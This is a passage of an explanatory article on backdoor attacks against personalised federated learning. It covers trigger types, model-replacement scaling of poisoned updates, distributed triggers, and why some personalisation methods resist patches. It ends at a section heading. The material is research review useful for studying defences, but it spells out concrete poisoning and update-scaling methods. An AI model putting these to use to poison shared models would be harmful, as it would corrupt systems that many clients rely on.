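# Backdoor attacks on personalised models in federated learning

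## What is a personalised federated model, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many parties that do not want to pool it. Each party, which may be a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. In personalised federated learning, a later variant, each party also keeps its own model, fitted to its own data.

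Keeping the data private also makes it easier for a party to cheat, because the server never sees the training examples and can do little to check how a party arrived at its parameters. A malicious party can plant a backdoor by training its copy to handle ordinary inputs correctly but to assign any input with a certain mark or property, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chooses. If the backdoor survives the combining step, it reaches everyone who uses the shared model. Whether it also reaches the personalised models depends on which parameters the parties exchange and what they do with them afterwards.

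### One round of federated averaging

In the field's vocabulary the parties are clients and the shared model is the global model. A round of federated averaging (FedAvg), McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, begins when the server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ makes a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples, adjusting the parameters after each small batch in the direction that lowers the error, and ends with its own version $w^k_{t+1}$. It sends that version back. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

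$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

The sum is over the clients in that round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. Ten clients with equally large datasets each get a weight of one tenth. The result then goes to a new random group of clients, and the process repeats. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in personalised models, used 1,000 such rounds, with ten of its 100 clients in each.

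Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small digit-recognition networks. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly, but when they started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network. FedAvg relies on the second case, since every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

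### Why one model fits some clients badly

If the training examples were dealt out at random, each client's data would be a small, fair sample of the whole. Statisticians call such data IID, for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data are non-IID, because one person photographs boats and another photographs dogs. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of this by sorting a set of handwritten digits by label, cutting it into 200 pieces and giving two pieces to each of 100 clients, so that most clients held only two digits. With otherwise equal settings, their convolutional network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 rounds on shuffled data. They took the fact that it still reached 99% as a sign of robustness. But they measured accuracy on a common test set, and a model can score well there while performing poorly for particular clients.

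Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked out a simple case in which the damage is exact. Every client's correct answers come from a linear model with a common part $B^*$ and a private part $w_i^*$. The best single model for all $n$ clients uses the average of the private parts, $\bar w^*$, and is left with an error of

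$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\| B^*(\bar w^* - w_i^*)\right\|^2$$

which grows as the clients differ more and which no amount of extra data removes. Suppose there are two clients, and the right output is the input itself for one and minus the input for the other. The best shared model then answers zero to everything and suits neither. Training alone is no cure either, since a single client usually has too few examples, as Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, point out. Personalisation is a compromise between the two.

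Image experiments use a milder sort of disagreement. All clients agree on what a ship looks like and differ in how often they see one. Researchers usually produce this artificially from a public dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) describes the recipe. For each client, draw ten class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose every draw is a set of proportions adding up to one. A concentration parameter sets how even the draws are. Fan and colleagues set it to 0.5, and their appendix lists what the first client received:

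| Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 71 | 42 | 53 | 26 | 204 | 51 |

Ships make up 41% of this client's 500 images and only one image is a bird, whereas an even split would put 50 images in each class. A model that leans towards "ship" in doubtful cases serves this client well but would serve most others badly. The standard deviation of the class counts averages about 61 over the first ten clients. It falls to about 25 with a concentration of 5 and rises to about 103 with a concentration of 0.05, where one client holds 412 frogs among its 500 images.

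### What each client keeps and what it sends

Personalisation methods differ in how a client's own model relates to the global one. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) sort these methods into two families in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, and Fan and colleagues use the same classification.

In full model-sharing the clients exchange every parameter of a global model, and each client adapts from it. With $\theta_i$ for client $i$'s personalised parameters, $\theta_g$ for the global ones, $F$ for the network and $L$ for the loss (a measure of error on an example $x$ with correct label $y$), the objective is

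$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(F(x;\theta_i),y) + R(\theta_i,\theta_g)\big]$$

Here $D_i$ is the client's own data and $R$ is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the personalised model moves away from the global one.

The plainest example is *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020), in which each client trains two models. The client trains a copy of the global model in the ordinary way and sends the change to the server. It also trains a second model, $\theta_i$, which never leaves the device, on its own loss plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_g\rVert^2$, where $\theta_g$ is the global model. At $\lambda = 0$ the second model is purely local, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the global model. If the client's own loss for a single parameter is $\frac12(\theta_i-2)^2$, which is lowest at 2, and the global model's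 value is 3, then the combined loss is lowest at $(2+3\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. This is 2.5 for $\lambda=1$ and about 2.09 for $\lambda=0.1$, the strength Fan and colleagues used.

Dinh and colleagues' method, pFedMe, has the same squared penalty but connects the two models more closely. A Ditto client trains its copy of the global model directly on its data. A pFedMe client first finds the personalised model that minimises loss plus penalty, then moves its copy of the global model a step towards that personalised model. It repeats this several times and then sends the copy. Fine-tuning has no penalty. After federated training ends, the client continues training the final global model on its own data, so the personalised model is linked to the global model only by its starting point.

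Papers disagree about whether FedProx is a personalised method. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced it as a small modification of FedAvg for clients that differ from one another. It penalises the distance between a client's working copy and the global model the client received. Li and colleagues remark in the Ditto paper that FedProx produces one global model and no personalised ones. Fan and colleagues count it as personalised and report separate figures for its global and personalised models, so they presumably treat the client's locally trained copy as its personal model.

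In partial model-sharing, some parameters never leave the client. There is no distance penalty. Instead there is a constraint, where $\Lambda$ lists the positions of the shared parameters:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(F(x;\theta_i),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i[k]=\theta_g[k]\ \text{ for all } k\in\Lambda$$

The shared positions are identical for everyone and the remaining ones are free.

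Collins and colleagues' FedRep splits the network near its end. The long first part, the feature extractor, turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a small classifier (the "head") turns those numbers into a class. In each round, the client updates its head with the extractor held fixed, then updates the extractor with the head held fixed, and sends only the extractor to the server.

*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead leaves batch-normalisation layers out of the averaging. These layers, found in many networks, rescale the signals passing through the network according to their mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. FedBN was designed for non-IID data in which clients see the same mix of classes but the images look different, as when hospitals use different scanners. Fan and colleagues instead test it on clients that differ in class mix.

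| Method | What the client keeps to itself | What the client sends |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The copy it adapts after federated training | All parameters during training, nothing afterwards |
| FedProx | Its locally trained copy, where an experiment counts that as personalised | All parameters |
| Ditto | A separate personalised model | All parameters of its copy of the global model |
| pFedMe | A separate personalised model | All parameters of its copy of the global model |
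| FedBN | The batch-normalisation layers | Everything else |
| FedRep | The classifier | The feature extractor |

The training data stay on the client in every row. The middle column matters most to an attacker because messages from other clients never directly change what it lists.

### Training a backdoor in

A compromised client is one whose data and local training the attacker controls. When the server picks it, it trains its copy of the global model on two tasks at once. Fan and colleagues write the mixture as

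$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[(1-\alpha)\,L(F(x;\theta_g),y) + \alpha\,L(F(x+T(x);\theta_g),y_t)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. In the second, $T(x)$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the target class, so this term is small when the model classifies triggered inputs as $y_t$. The poisoning rate $\alpha$ divides the weight between the two terms, and all the attacks in Fan and colleagues' comparison use 0.2. The clean term also helps the attacker, because a model that did badly on clean inputs would attract attention. The trigger may be, for example, a pasted patch or a pattern built from the target class's features. When the trigger is a real property of unaltered images, such as a car's colour, $T(x)$ is zero and the attacker selects the images that have that property.

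Studies make different assumptions about what else the attacker can do. The weaker assumption is that the attacker can only poison data, which Qin and colleagues call the black-box setting. The attacker changes images and labels in one client's dataset, and the client's software trains on them as usual. Qin and colleagues prefer this assumption as the more practical one, since the attacker needs neither computing resources nor access to the device's internals.

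The stronger assumption is that the attacker fully controls the client's training. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), the attacker controls the local data and the training procedure, including its settings, can alter the finished parameters before submitting them, and can change tactics from round to round. Fan and colleagues also assume complete control of the compromised clients. In both papers, the attacker does not control the server's averaging rule or the honest clients' training.

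The studies also differ in how often malicious clients take part in training. Qin and colleagues have one malicious client, which takes part in every tenth round. Fan and colleagues compromise ten of 100 clients and sample ten of the 100 each round, so on average one compromised client takes part per round, ten times the rate in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Qin and colleagues' attacks are therefore easier for a personalisation method to resist.

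### Reading the attack success rate

Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that a model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants a high ASR without reducing clean accuracy. A backdoor is therefore hard to detect from clean accuracy alone, which stayed between 80.4% and 81.9% under the seven attacks that Fan and colleagues ran against FedBN on CIFAR-10.

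A model with no backdoor can still have an ASR of about 10%. Suppose the test images are divided among ten equally common classes, and the target class is "bird". A perfect model that ignores the trigger still classifies the tenth of the images that are birds as "bird", so its ASR is 10%. A model that guesses at random scores the same. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor by plain data poisoning, the attack failed, and its measured success stayed at 10% because a tenth of the dataset are birds. Fan and colleagues similarly measured ASRs between 10.1% and 11.1% for FedBN and FedRep models whose federated training included no attack. On a ten-class task, then, an ASR near 10% means there is no working backdoor, and one of 15% means the backdoor barely works.

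The floor depends on the task. It is about 1% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so an ASR of 10% would be a real but weak effect. If experimenters remove the images that truly belong to the target class, the floor is lower because it includes only the model's ordinary mistakes. Fan and colleagues measure each personalised model on its client's own test set. If those test sets have the same class mix as the training data, the client in the table above would show an ASR of around 40% for the target class "ship" without any attack. Averaging over many clients should even out these differences, but a high ASR for a single client would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

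### What scaling an update does

Plain averaging dilutes the attacker's change. Suppose the server samples ten clients with equal amounts of data, and one of them is compromised. One parameter is 2.0 in the global model, and the compromised client's poisoned training moves it to 3.0. Late in training, honest clients hardly change anything, so the other nine send back roughly 2.0. The average is $(9 \times 2.0 + 3.0)/10 = 2.1$, so a tenth of the attacker's change gets through, and honest clients may undo that in later rounds.

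Now let the compromised client multiply its change by ten before sending it. The change was 1.0, so it submits $2.0 + 10 \times 1.0 = 12.0$, and the average becomes $(9 \times 2.0 + 12.0)/10 = 3.0$. The same happens to every other parameter, and the new global model is the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. With $G$ for the global model, $X$ for the backdoored one and $\gamma$ for the scaling factor, the client submits

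$$G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

and picks $\gamma$ to cancel its own weight in the average. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) writes the factor as the number of examples held by all the sampled clients divided by the number the attacker's client holds, which is ten here. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 100 in their own runs, because their server added up ten updates and divided by all 100 clients.

In those runs, a single scaled update raised the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, and the accuracy then declined gradually. A single unscaled update failed to plant the backdoor. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and scaled their updates did as well on CIFAR-10 as one who controlled 20% without scaling.

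Scaling worked less well in later experiments. *Curse or Redemption* (2021) tried factors of 5 and 10 and found that the ASR rose only slightly while accuracy fell. In Fan and colleagues' comparison of seven attacks under plain FedAvg, scaling by ten had the lowest ASR, 63.8%, and left clean accuracy at 68.0%, while the other six kept it near 79%. Part of the reason may be that the scaled updates overshoot. With ten compromised clients among 100, about a quarter of the rounds will contain two or more, and if two both scale by ten, the parameter in the example lands at 4.0 instead of 3.0. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this by having attackers in the same round divide one update between them. Fan and colleagues do not mention doing this.

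Even a perfect replacement gives the attacker control of only the global model. Suppose the parameter is now 3.0 in the global model, while an honest client's own data would put it at 2.0. If the client runs Ditto with $\lambda = 0.1$, its personalised copy settles at about 2.09, as in the earlier calculation. If it runs FedRep, it adopts the full 3.0 when the parameter belongs to the feature extractor, but none of the change when it belongs to the classifier. Personalisation can stop a backdoor because the client's model can differ from the global model in these ways.

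## What makes a trigger artificial or natural?

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. The outcome depends partly on the trigger, so it helps to sort triggers by what a model learns about them from honest clients' clean data. Among the clean examples that contain the trigger, let $q$ be the share whose correct label is the target class.

An artificial trigger, such as a patch of coloured pixels, occurs in no clean example, so training on clean data provides no direct evidence for or against linking the trigger to the attacker's label. This training can still damage the backdoor as a side effect, because it changes parameters throughout the network.

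A semantic trigger occurs in real data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify green cars as birds. Any green car among an honest client's images has the label "automobile", so $q$ is zero and training on each such image works against the backdoor.

A natural-feature trigger imitates a feature that models already use to recognise the target class. For "bird", this might be the texture of feathers. Most images with that texture are of birds, so $q$ is close to one, and honest clients unknowingly reinforce the link between the texture and the label.

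### Patterns that clean data do not contain

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, defines artificial backdoors as those whose "key" does not exist naturally in the samples. The usual example is a patch. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) drew a small "x" in the corner of handwritten digits and stuck a yellow Post-it note on stop signs. Their sign classifier recognised the note reliably and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. A patch of three by three pixels covers only nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

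Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. The network therefore still responded to the trigger, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show how often it gave the answer the attacker had chosen, which is what ASR measures.

A model must also learn to give the attacker's label only when the trigger pattern is present. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a pixel pattern to five images in each batch of 64 and relabelled them "bird", they also needed 20,000 clean images. With fewer, the model overfitted and classified most inputs as "bird".

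In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made the pattern fainter by blending it into the image. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the original and the pattern. If the pattern has a weight of 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 blended with a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes $0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 50 = 185$. On face recognition, about 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 were enough for an ASR above 90%. Qin and colleagues used this Blended trigger against personalised models, with a Hello Kitty picture as the pattern.

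Their tests also included SIG, a sinusoid introduced by Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. It adds to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image $m$ columns wide the value

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$$

Barni and colleagues set the strength $\Delta$ to 20 and the frequency $f$ to 6 for traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide. This adds six faint vertical bands, in which brightness rises and falls by up to 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The formula slightly alters nearly every pixel, although Qin and colleagues describe SIG as leaving the image's pixels unchanged.

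Barni and colleagues left the labels unchanged and added their signal only to training images that belonged to the target class, so someone checking the dataset would find no wrong labels. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because a network can classify a correctly labelled 50 km/h sign by its numeral and ignore the bands. If the label were wrong, the network could learn it only from the bands. On handwritten digits, where they used a gradual brightening from left to right instead of a sinusoid, they had to alter a large part of the target class. When the target was "4" and 20% of the training 4s carried the signal, the network classified 23% of other digits with the signal as 4s. This rose to 67% when 30% of the training 4s carried it. According to them, attacks that change labels need to alter only 1% to 4% of samples.

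In federated learning, an attacker with several compromised clients can also split a trigger among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided one pattern into four blocks. Each compromised client trained on images with only one block, and the attacker then used images with all four to attack the finished model. In one example, the poisoned model classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image carried any single block, but as a 2, the target class, when it carried all four.

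Fifty rounds after four clients had each planted part of a pattern in a model trained on handwritten digits, the ASR was 89%, compared with 21% when a single attacker had planted the whole pattern. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels nearly equal in the two attacks. But the four clients each submitted a scaled update in a different round, while the single attacker submitted only one, so the extra updates may explain some of the advantage.

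*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) extends the idea with the Full Combination Backdoor Attack (FCBA). Compromised clients train on combinations of blocks as well as single blocks, so that the model also learns how the blocks go together. A trigger split into four blocks gives four single blocks, six pairs and four triples, not counting the whole pattern. Honest clients' data contains none of these combinations, so the trigger is as artificial as a single patch.

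Xie and colleagues' experiments on placement show that a trigger's absence from clean data is a matter of degree. A patch may be new to the model even though the pixels it covers are not. On loan records, a trigger in six features that mattered little to the ordinary task had an ASR of 85.72% after 20 further rounds, while one in six features that mattered a lot had an ASR of 0%. On handwritten digits, moving the pattern from the upper left corner to the centre, where the digit is, reduced a score measured 40 rounds later from 91.57% to 1.45%. Xie and colleagues call that score "main accuracy", but they present it as evidence of forgetting, so it is almost certainly the ASR.

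### Real images with wrong labels

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used semantic triggers, which require no image editing. They searched CIFAR-10 for cars with an unusual property and found 30 images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. The attacker labelled these images "bird". The researchers kept three images of each kind for testing and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so they measured the attack's success on very few distinct photographs.

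The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that green cars resemble images that honest clients already have, so honest updates overwrite the backdoor sooner. In word prediction, where the trigger is the beginning of a sentence and the attacker chooses the next word, they similarly found that backdoors using common sentences tended to fade faster.

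*Attack of the Tails* turned this observation into a method. Its edge-case triggers are sets of inputs $x$ whose probability under the data distribution is small but not zero:

$$0 < P_X(x) \le p$$

For CIFAR-10, the researchers collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". For handwritten digits, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labelled them "1". A clean model would normally classify such inputs correctly, but they are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data.

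There are two reasons why rarity should protect a backdoor. One is that honest clients seldom hold the images that would correct it. The other is that the attacker can make a smaller change to the model, as a calculation in *Attack of the Tails* shows for one layer. Let $h(x)$ be what the layer receives for an ordinary plane and $h(x')$ what it receives for a Southwest plane, and let the attacker change the layer's weights by $\Delta$. The output for the ordinary plane must stay the same, so $\Delta h(x)=0$. The output for the Southwest plane must move by some amount $s$ towards "truck", so $\Delta h(x')=s$. Subtracting one from the other gives $\Delta\,(h(x')-h(x))=s$, and therefore

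$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert}$$

If $s$ has length 1 and the two planes are 0.1 apart inside the network, the size of the change must be at least 10. If they are 2 apart, the minimum is 0.5. The bound applies to backdoors built this way, which alter one layer and keep the outputs for clean inputs exactly the same.

The researchers tested the first reason by giving honest clients some of the edge-case images with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients held a larger share of these images, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

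In the main experiments of both papers, however, honest clients had none of the trigger images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues moved all of their trigger images to the attacker, and CIFAR-10 has no Southwest planes. The clean data contradicted the backdoor only indirectly, through correctly labelled images of other cars and planes, and in that respect these triggers were close to artificial ones. Qin and colleagues even describe edge-case images as coming from other data distributions.

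Personalisation complicates this because an image that is rare across all clients may be common for one of them. Someone who photographs planes at an airport that Southwest uses may have hundreds of correctly labelled photographs of its planes. Training on them should remove the backdoor from that person's model, but a client with no such photographs has no data to correct it.

### Two meanings of "natural"

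A trigger can be natural because the input is real and unaltered, or because the feature truly predicts the target class. If the target class is bird, a photograph of a green car is natural only in the first sense, since being green is no evidence that something is a bird. Bad-PFL, the natural-feature attack by Fan and colleagues, computes a change to the image that can give a car some of the features by which models recognise birds, so its trigger is natural only in the second sense. A corner patch is natural in neither sense. An image can also be natural in both senses, as when a model mistakes a car parked by the sea for a ship because of the water, but this is an ordinary error that happens without an attacker.

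The two meanings lead to opposite expectations about persistence. If the feature really predicts the target class, clean training should support the trigger, and more common features are better for the attacker. If the trigger is a real input with the wrong label, clean training works against it, and common features are the worst choice.

Some recent work uses "natural" more loosely, for an addition that could plausibly have been in the original image. SABLE, the attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), edits realistic details such as sunglasses into images instead of adding patches. The result looks like an ordinary photograph even though it has been altered, and the sunglasses need not be related to the target class.

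### Coughs and sunglasses in a network without a server

*CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) tested additions of this kind in decentralised federated learning, where there is no server and each participant, or node, combines its model with its neighbours' models. In the speech task, the trigger is a cough and the target class is the word "stop". In the image task, where the model recognises hair colour, the trigger is a pair of sunglasses and the target class is black hair.

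The attacker first prepares pairs of recordings of "stop", with and without a cough. A compromised node passes both recordings through the model's encoder $h$, the part before the classifier, and takes the difference between the results. It averages these differences over the pairs in a batch to get $\bar\delta$, the typical effect of a cough. Then it adds this effect to the representation of a clean recording $x_s$ of some other word,

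$$z = h(x_s) + \bar\delta$$

and trains the classifier to label $z$ as "stop". The model learns that a cough pushes any word towards "stop", although the attacker never needs a recording of another word with a cough in it. For images, the method uses the differences from individual pairs instead of an average.

Feng and Stiller call the attack clean-label because every stored recording keeps its true label. But during training, the attack assigns the target label to the altered representation of a different word. An attacker who could change the data but not the training procedure could not do this.

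In the main experiment, three of ten nodes were malicious, all nodes were connected and the data were IID. After 20 rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) on speech averaged 51.2% across nine rules for combining models. It was between 85% and 96% with five of the rules, including plain averaging, and below 2% with the other four. The average ASR was 71.1% on the titles of online posts, 25.7% on records of device behaviour and 20.3% on hair colour.

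The attack's success depended heavily on its setting. The speech results below are again averages over the nine rules, with 30% malicious nodes unless the row lists a different share.

| Setting | ASR |
|---|---|
| Ten nodes, 10% malicious | 1.1% |
| Ten nodes, 30% malicious | 51.2% |
| Ten nodes, 50% malicious | 81.6% |
| Fifty nodes | 6.0% |
| Ten nodes, strongly non-IID data (Dirichlet concentration 0.1) | 11.3% |

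The non-IID row is closest to the conditions in which people use personalisation. Clean accuracy also fell in that row, from 96.3% to 64.7%. Feng and Stiller did not test personalised models.

Realism alone does not seem to explain CACTUS's successes. SABLE, the other attack in the comparison built on realistic edits, had a lower average ASR than BadNets on all four tasks. On speech, SABLE reached 0.4% and BadNets 1.4%. How CACTUS trains the model probably matters more than the realism of a trigger such as a cough.

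Feng and Stiller also give no ASR for a model trained without an attack, so their device-behaviour result is hard to interpret. The trigger in that experiment moves five measurements towards their typical values for a device without malware. If the target class is "normal", as the design suggests, the trigger is a real feature of that class, and even a model trained without an attack might classify some of the altered records as normal.

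### What the attacker needs when using the backdoor

| Trigger | What the attacker needs at the time of use | Inputs it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, including the assembled blocks of DBA and FCBA | A fixed pattern to paste in, or in some cases an object to attach or wear | Any input the attacker can mark |
| Blended overlay or sinusoid | Control of the digital image and a fixed pattern | Any image the attacker can edit |
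| Semantic or edge-case trigger | Nothing, if the property occurs by itself | Only inputs with that property |
| Computed perturbation | Control of the digital image and a model from which to compute the change | Any image the attacker can edit |

Chen and colleagues showed that an object a person wears can act as a trigger. When different people wore a particular pair of reading glasses, the face-recognition system identified them as the target person from several angles, while another pair had no such effect. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model. Coughs and sunglasses might also work as physical triggers, but Feng and Stiller added theirs digitally, and *Beyond Corner Patches* leaves physical tests to future work.

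Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors strictly more powerful than pixel patterns because other people can set them off. In their example, a backdoored model in a car mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car that uses the model and passes such a billboard is affected, and the attacker does not have to tamper with the billboard or the camera. However, a semantic backdoor works on fewer images than a pixel pattern, which works on any image. A racing-stripe backdoor, for example, cannot make the model misclassify a plain white car.

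They also call pixel patterns strictly weaker than adversarial perturbations, arguing that an attacker who can edit the input could fool an unpoisoned model directly. That holds only if the attacker can compute a suitable perturbation, whereas someone can apply a trigger such as a Post-it note without access to any model. A compromised client has a model, but not the victim's personalised one, so a perturbation computed on the client's model may not work on the victim's.

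## Why do patch backdoors often fail to reach personalised models?

In a patch backdoor, some of the network's parameters respond to the patch, and others turn that response into the target class. Under plain federated averaging, every client downloads both sets of parameters. A personalised model may lack one set, because each client trains some or all of that model on its own data, in which the patch never appears.

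Personalisation methods vary greatly in how well they protect against patch backdoors. In the first broad comparison, patches hardly worked against clients that kept a private classifier, but worked nearly as well as before against most of the methods in which clients exchange every parameter.

### Four triggers against six methods

Qin and colleagues present their 2023 experiments as the first study of backdoors in personalised federated learning, but an early version of *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* appeared in 2022. That paper targets a special design in which a single network, called a hypernetwork, generates every client's model. The claim to be first is therefore safest for Qin and colleagues' comparison across common methods.

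Qin and colleagues tested a three-by-three-pixel patch in the lower right corner, the Blended picture, the SIG sinusoid and edge-case images on six personalisation methods: fine-tuning, Ditto, pFedMe, FedEM, FedBN and FedRep. In FedEM, a form of full model-sharing, clients jointly train several base models and each client mixes them in its own proportions. They used CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with each of 200 clients holding one writer's characters.

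The attacker could alter the data of only one client, which took part in every tenth round out of 1,000. For the patch, Blended and SIG, it put the trigger on half of that client's images, which on CIFAR-10 was 275 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.55%. This was enough to backdoor the global model. With ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the ASR under FedAvg was 89.2% for the patch and 97.5% for Blended. Qin and colleagues measured these rates on the other clients' test data, so the backdoor had spread beyond the attacker's client.

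FedRep kept the attack success rate below 20% for the Blended trigger and below 10% for the other three, so on CIFAR-10 only Blended may have left a weak backdoor. On ResNet-18, FedBN kept the rate below 20% for all four triggers. Fine-tuning, Ditto and FedEM gave no clear protection.

pFedMe did better than the other full-sharing methods, but Qin and colleagues trace this to the attacker's side. A compromised Ditto client updates its copy of the global model after every small batch, whereas in their version of pFedMe it does so only once per pass over its data. The attacker therefore has fewer chances to plant the backdoor. When they doubled the number of passes from three to six, Blended's ASR rose by 15%. At least some of pFedMe's apparent protection thus came from weak planting.

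### A private classifier that ignores the patch

A backdoor could fail under FedRep either because the shared feature extractor never learns to respond to the trigger or because its response doesn't change the private classifiers' predictions.

Qin and colleagues ran training images from the compromised client and four honest clients through the shared extractor. They plotted the outputs with t-SNE, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and keeps similar lists close together. The outputs for most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. They concluded that the extractor had learned the trigger and that the private classifiers stopped the attack.

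The plot is weaker evidence for Blended than for the patch. All Blended images contain the same faint picture, so an extractor trained without any attack might also put them close together, and Qin and colleagues show no such extractor for comparison. The patch covers only nine pixels, so it is less likely to have this effect without an attack.

An invented example shows how an extractor can carry a backdoor that a classifier does not use. Suppose the extractor turns each image into three numbers: $b$ for how bird-like it is, $c$ for how car-like it is, and $z$ for whether it contains the patch. On every clean image, $z$ is zero. The classifier computes two scores and picks the class with the higher one:

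$$\text{bird} = b + wz, \qquad \text{car} = c$$

A photograph of a car gives $b=0.5$, $c=2$ and $z=0$. Adding the patch changes $z$ to 1. The compromised client has trained its classifier until $w=5$, so the classifier gives the patched car a bird score of 5.5 and a car score of 2, and labels it "bird".

An honest FedRep client trains its own classifier on clean images. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial report on attacks against a shared classifier, give the gradient that such training follows. Each weight's gradient is an error multiplied by a feature, averaged over the images. For $w$ it comes to

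$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \operatorname{mean}\big[(p-t)\,z\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "bird", and $t$ is 1 for an image of a bird and 0 for any other image. Since $z$ is zero on every clean image, the gradient is zero and $w$ never changes. If the client's classifier starts with $w=0$, the patched car therefore scores 0.5 for "bird" and 2 for "car", and the attack fails.

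By the same arithmetic, a client that inherits its classifier from the global model keeps the backdoor. If it downloads $w=5$, then $w$ is still 5 after any amount of clean training, and the client still classifies the patched car as a bird. This would explain why Qin and colleagues' defence, Simple-Tuning, which resets the classifier before retraining it, works better than ordinary fine-tuning.

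Real extractors do not separate the patch so neatly. Some clean images will produce small values of $z$, so clean training does change $w$. The patch may also raise $b$, the bird number. Even a classifier that has had no contact with the attacker will label a patched car with $b=3$ and $c=2$ as a bird.

### Private scale and shift in FedBN

FedBN clients share the classifier, so their protection must come from the batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer turns a signal $x$ into

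$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running statistics, the mean and spread that the layer records during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. Many networks then replace negative results with zero, which removes the signal.

Qin and colleagues suggest that honest clients' private layers switch off the signals that carry the trigger. Suppose a patch produces $x=4$, and the compromised client's layer has mean $\mu=0$, standard deviation $\sigma=1$, scale $\gamma=1$ and shift $\beta=-1$. The layer outputs 3, which passes on to the next layer. An honest client with the same values except a scale of 0.2 gets $0.2\times4-1=-0.2$, which becomes zero. An honest client with the compromised client's scale and shift but a slightly different mean and standard deviation, say $\mu=0.3$ and $\sigma=1.2$, gets about 2.1, so the signal still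 gets through.

These numbers are invented, but Qin and colleagues' experiments with the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. The attack success rate on ResNet-18 reached 90% when clients kept only their running statistics private. Keeping only scale and shift private protected clients better than FedBN, which keeps the running statistics, scale and shift all private.

This result does not fit well with Qin and colleagues' broader conclusion that robustness increases with the degree of personalisation. The clients with private scale and shift had fewer private parameters than FedBN clients but were harder to attack. Robustness seems to depend more on which parameters stay private than on how many do.

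Qin and colleagues also tested whether the layers protect clients because they differ from client to client. With IID data, clients should end up with similar layers, so a trigger that gets through one client's layers should get through another's. Blended's ASR was higher on IID data, and FedBN no longer gave any protection on ResNet-18.

### How much of the backdoor a penalty carries over

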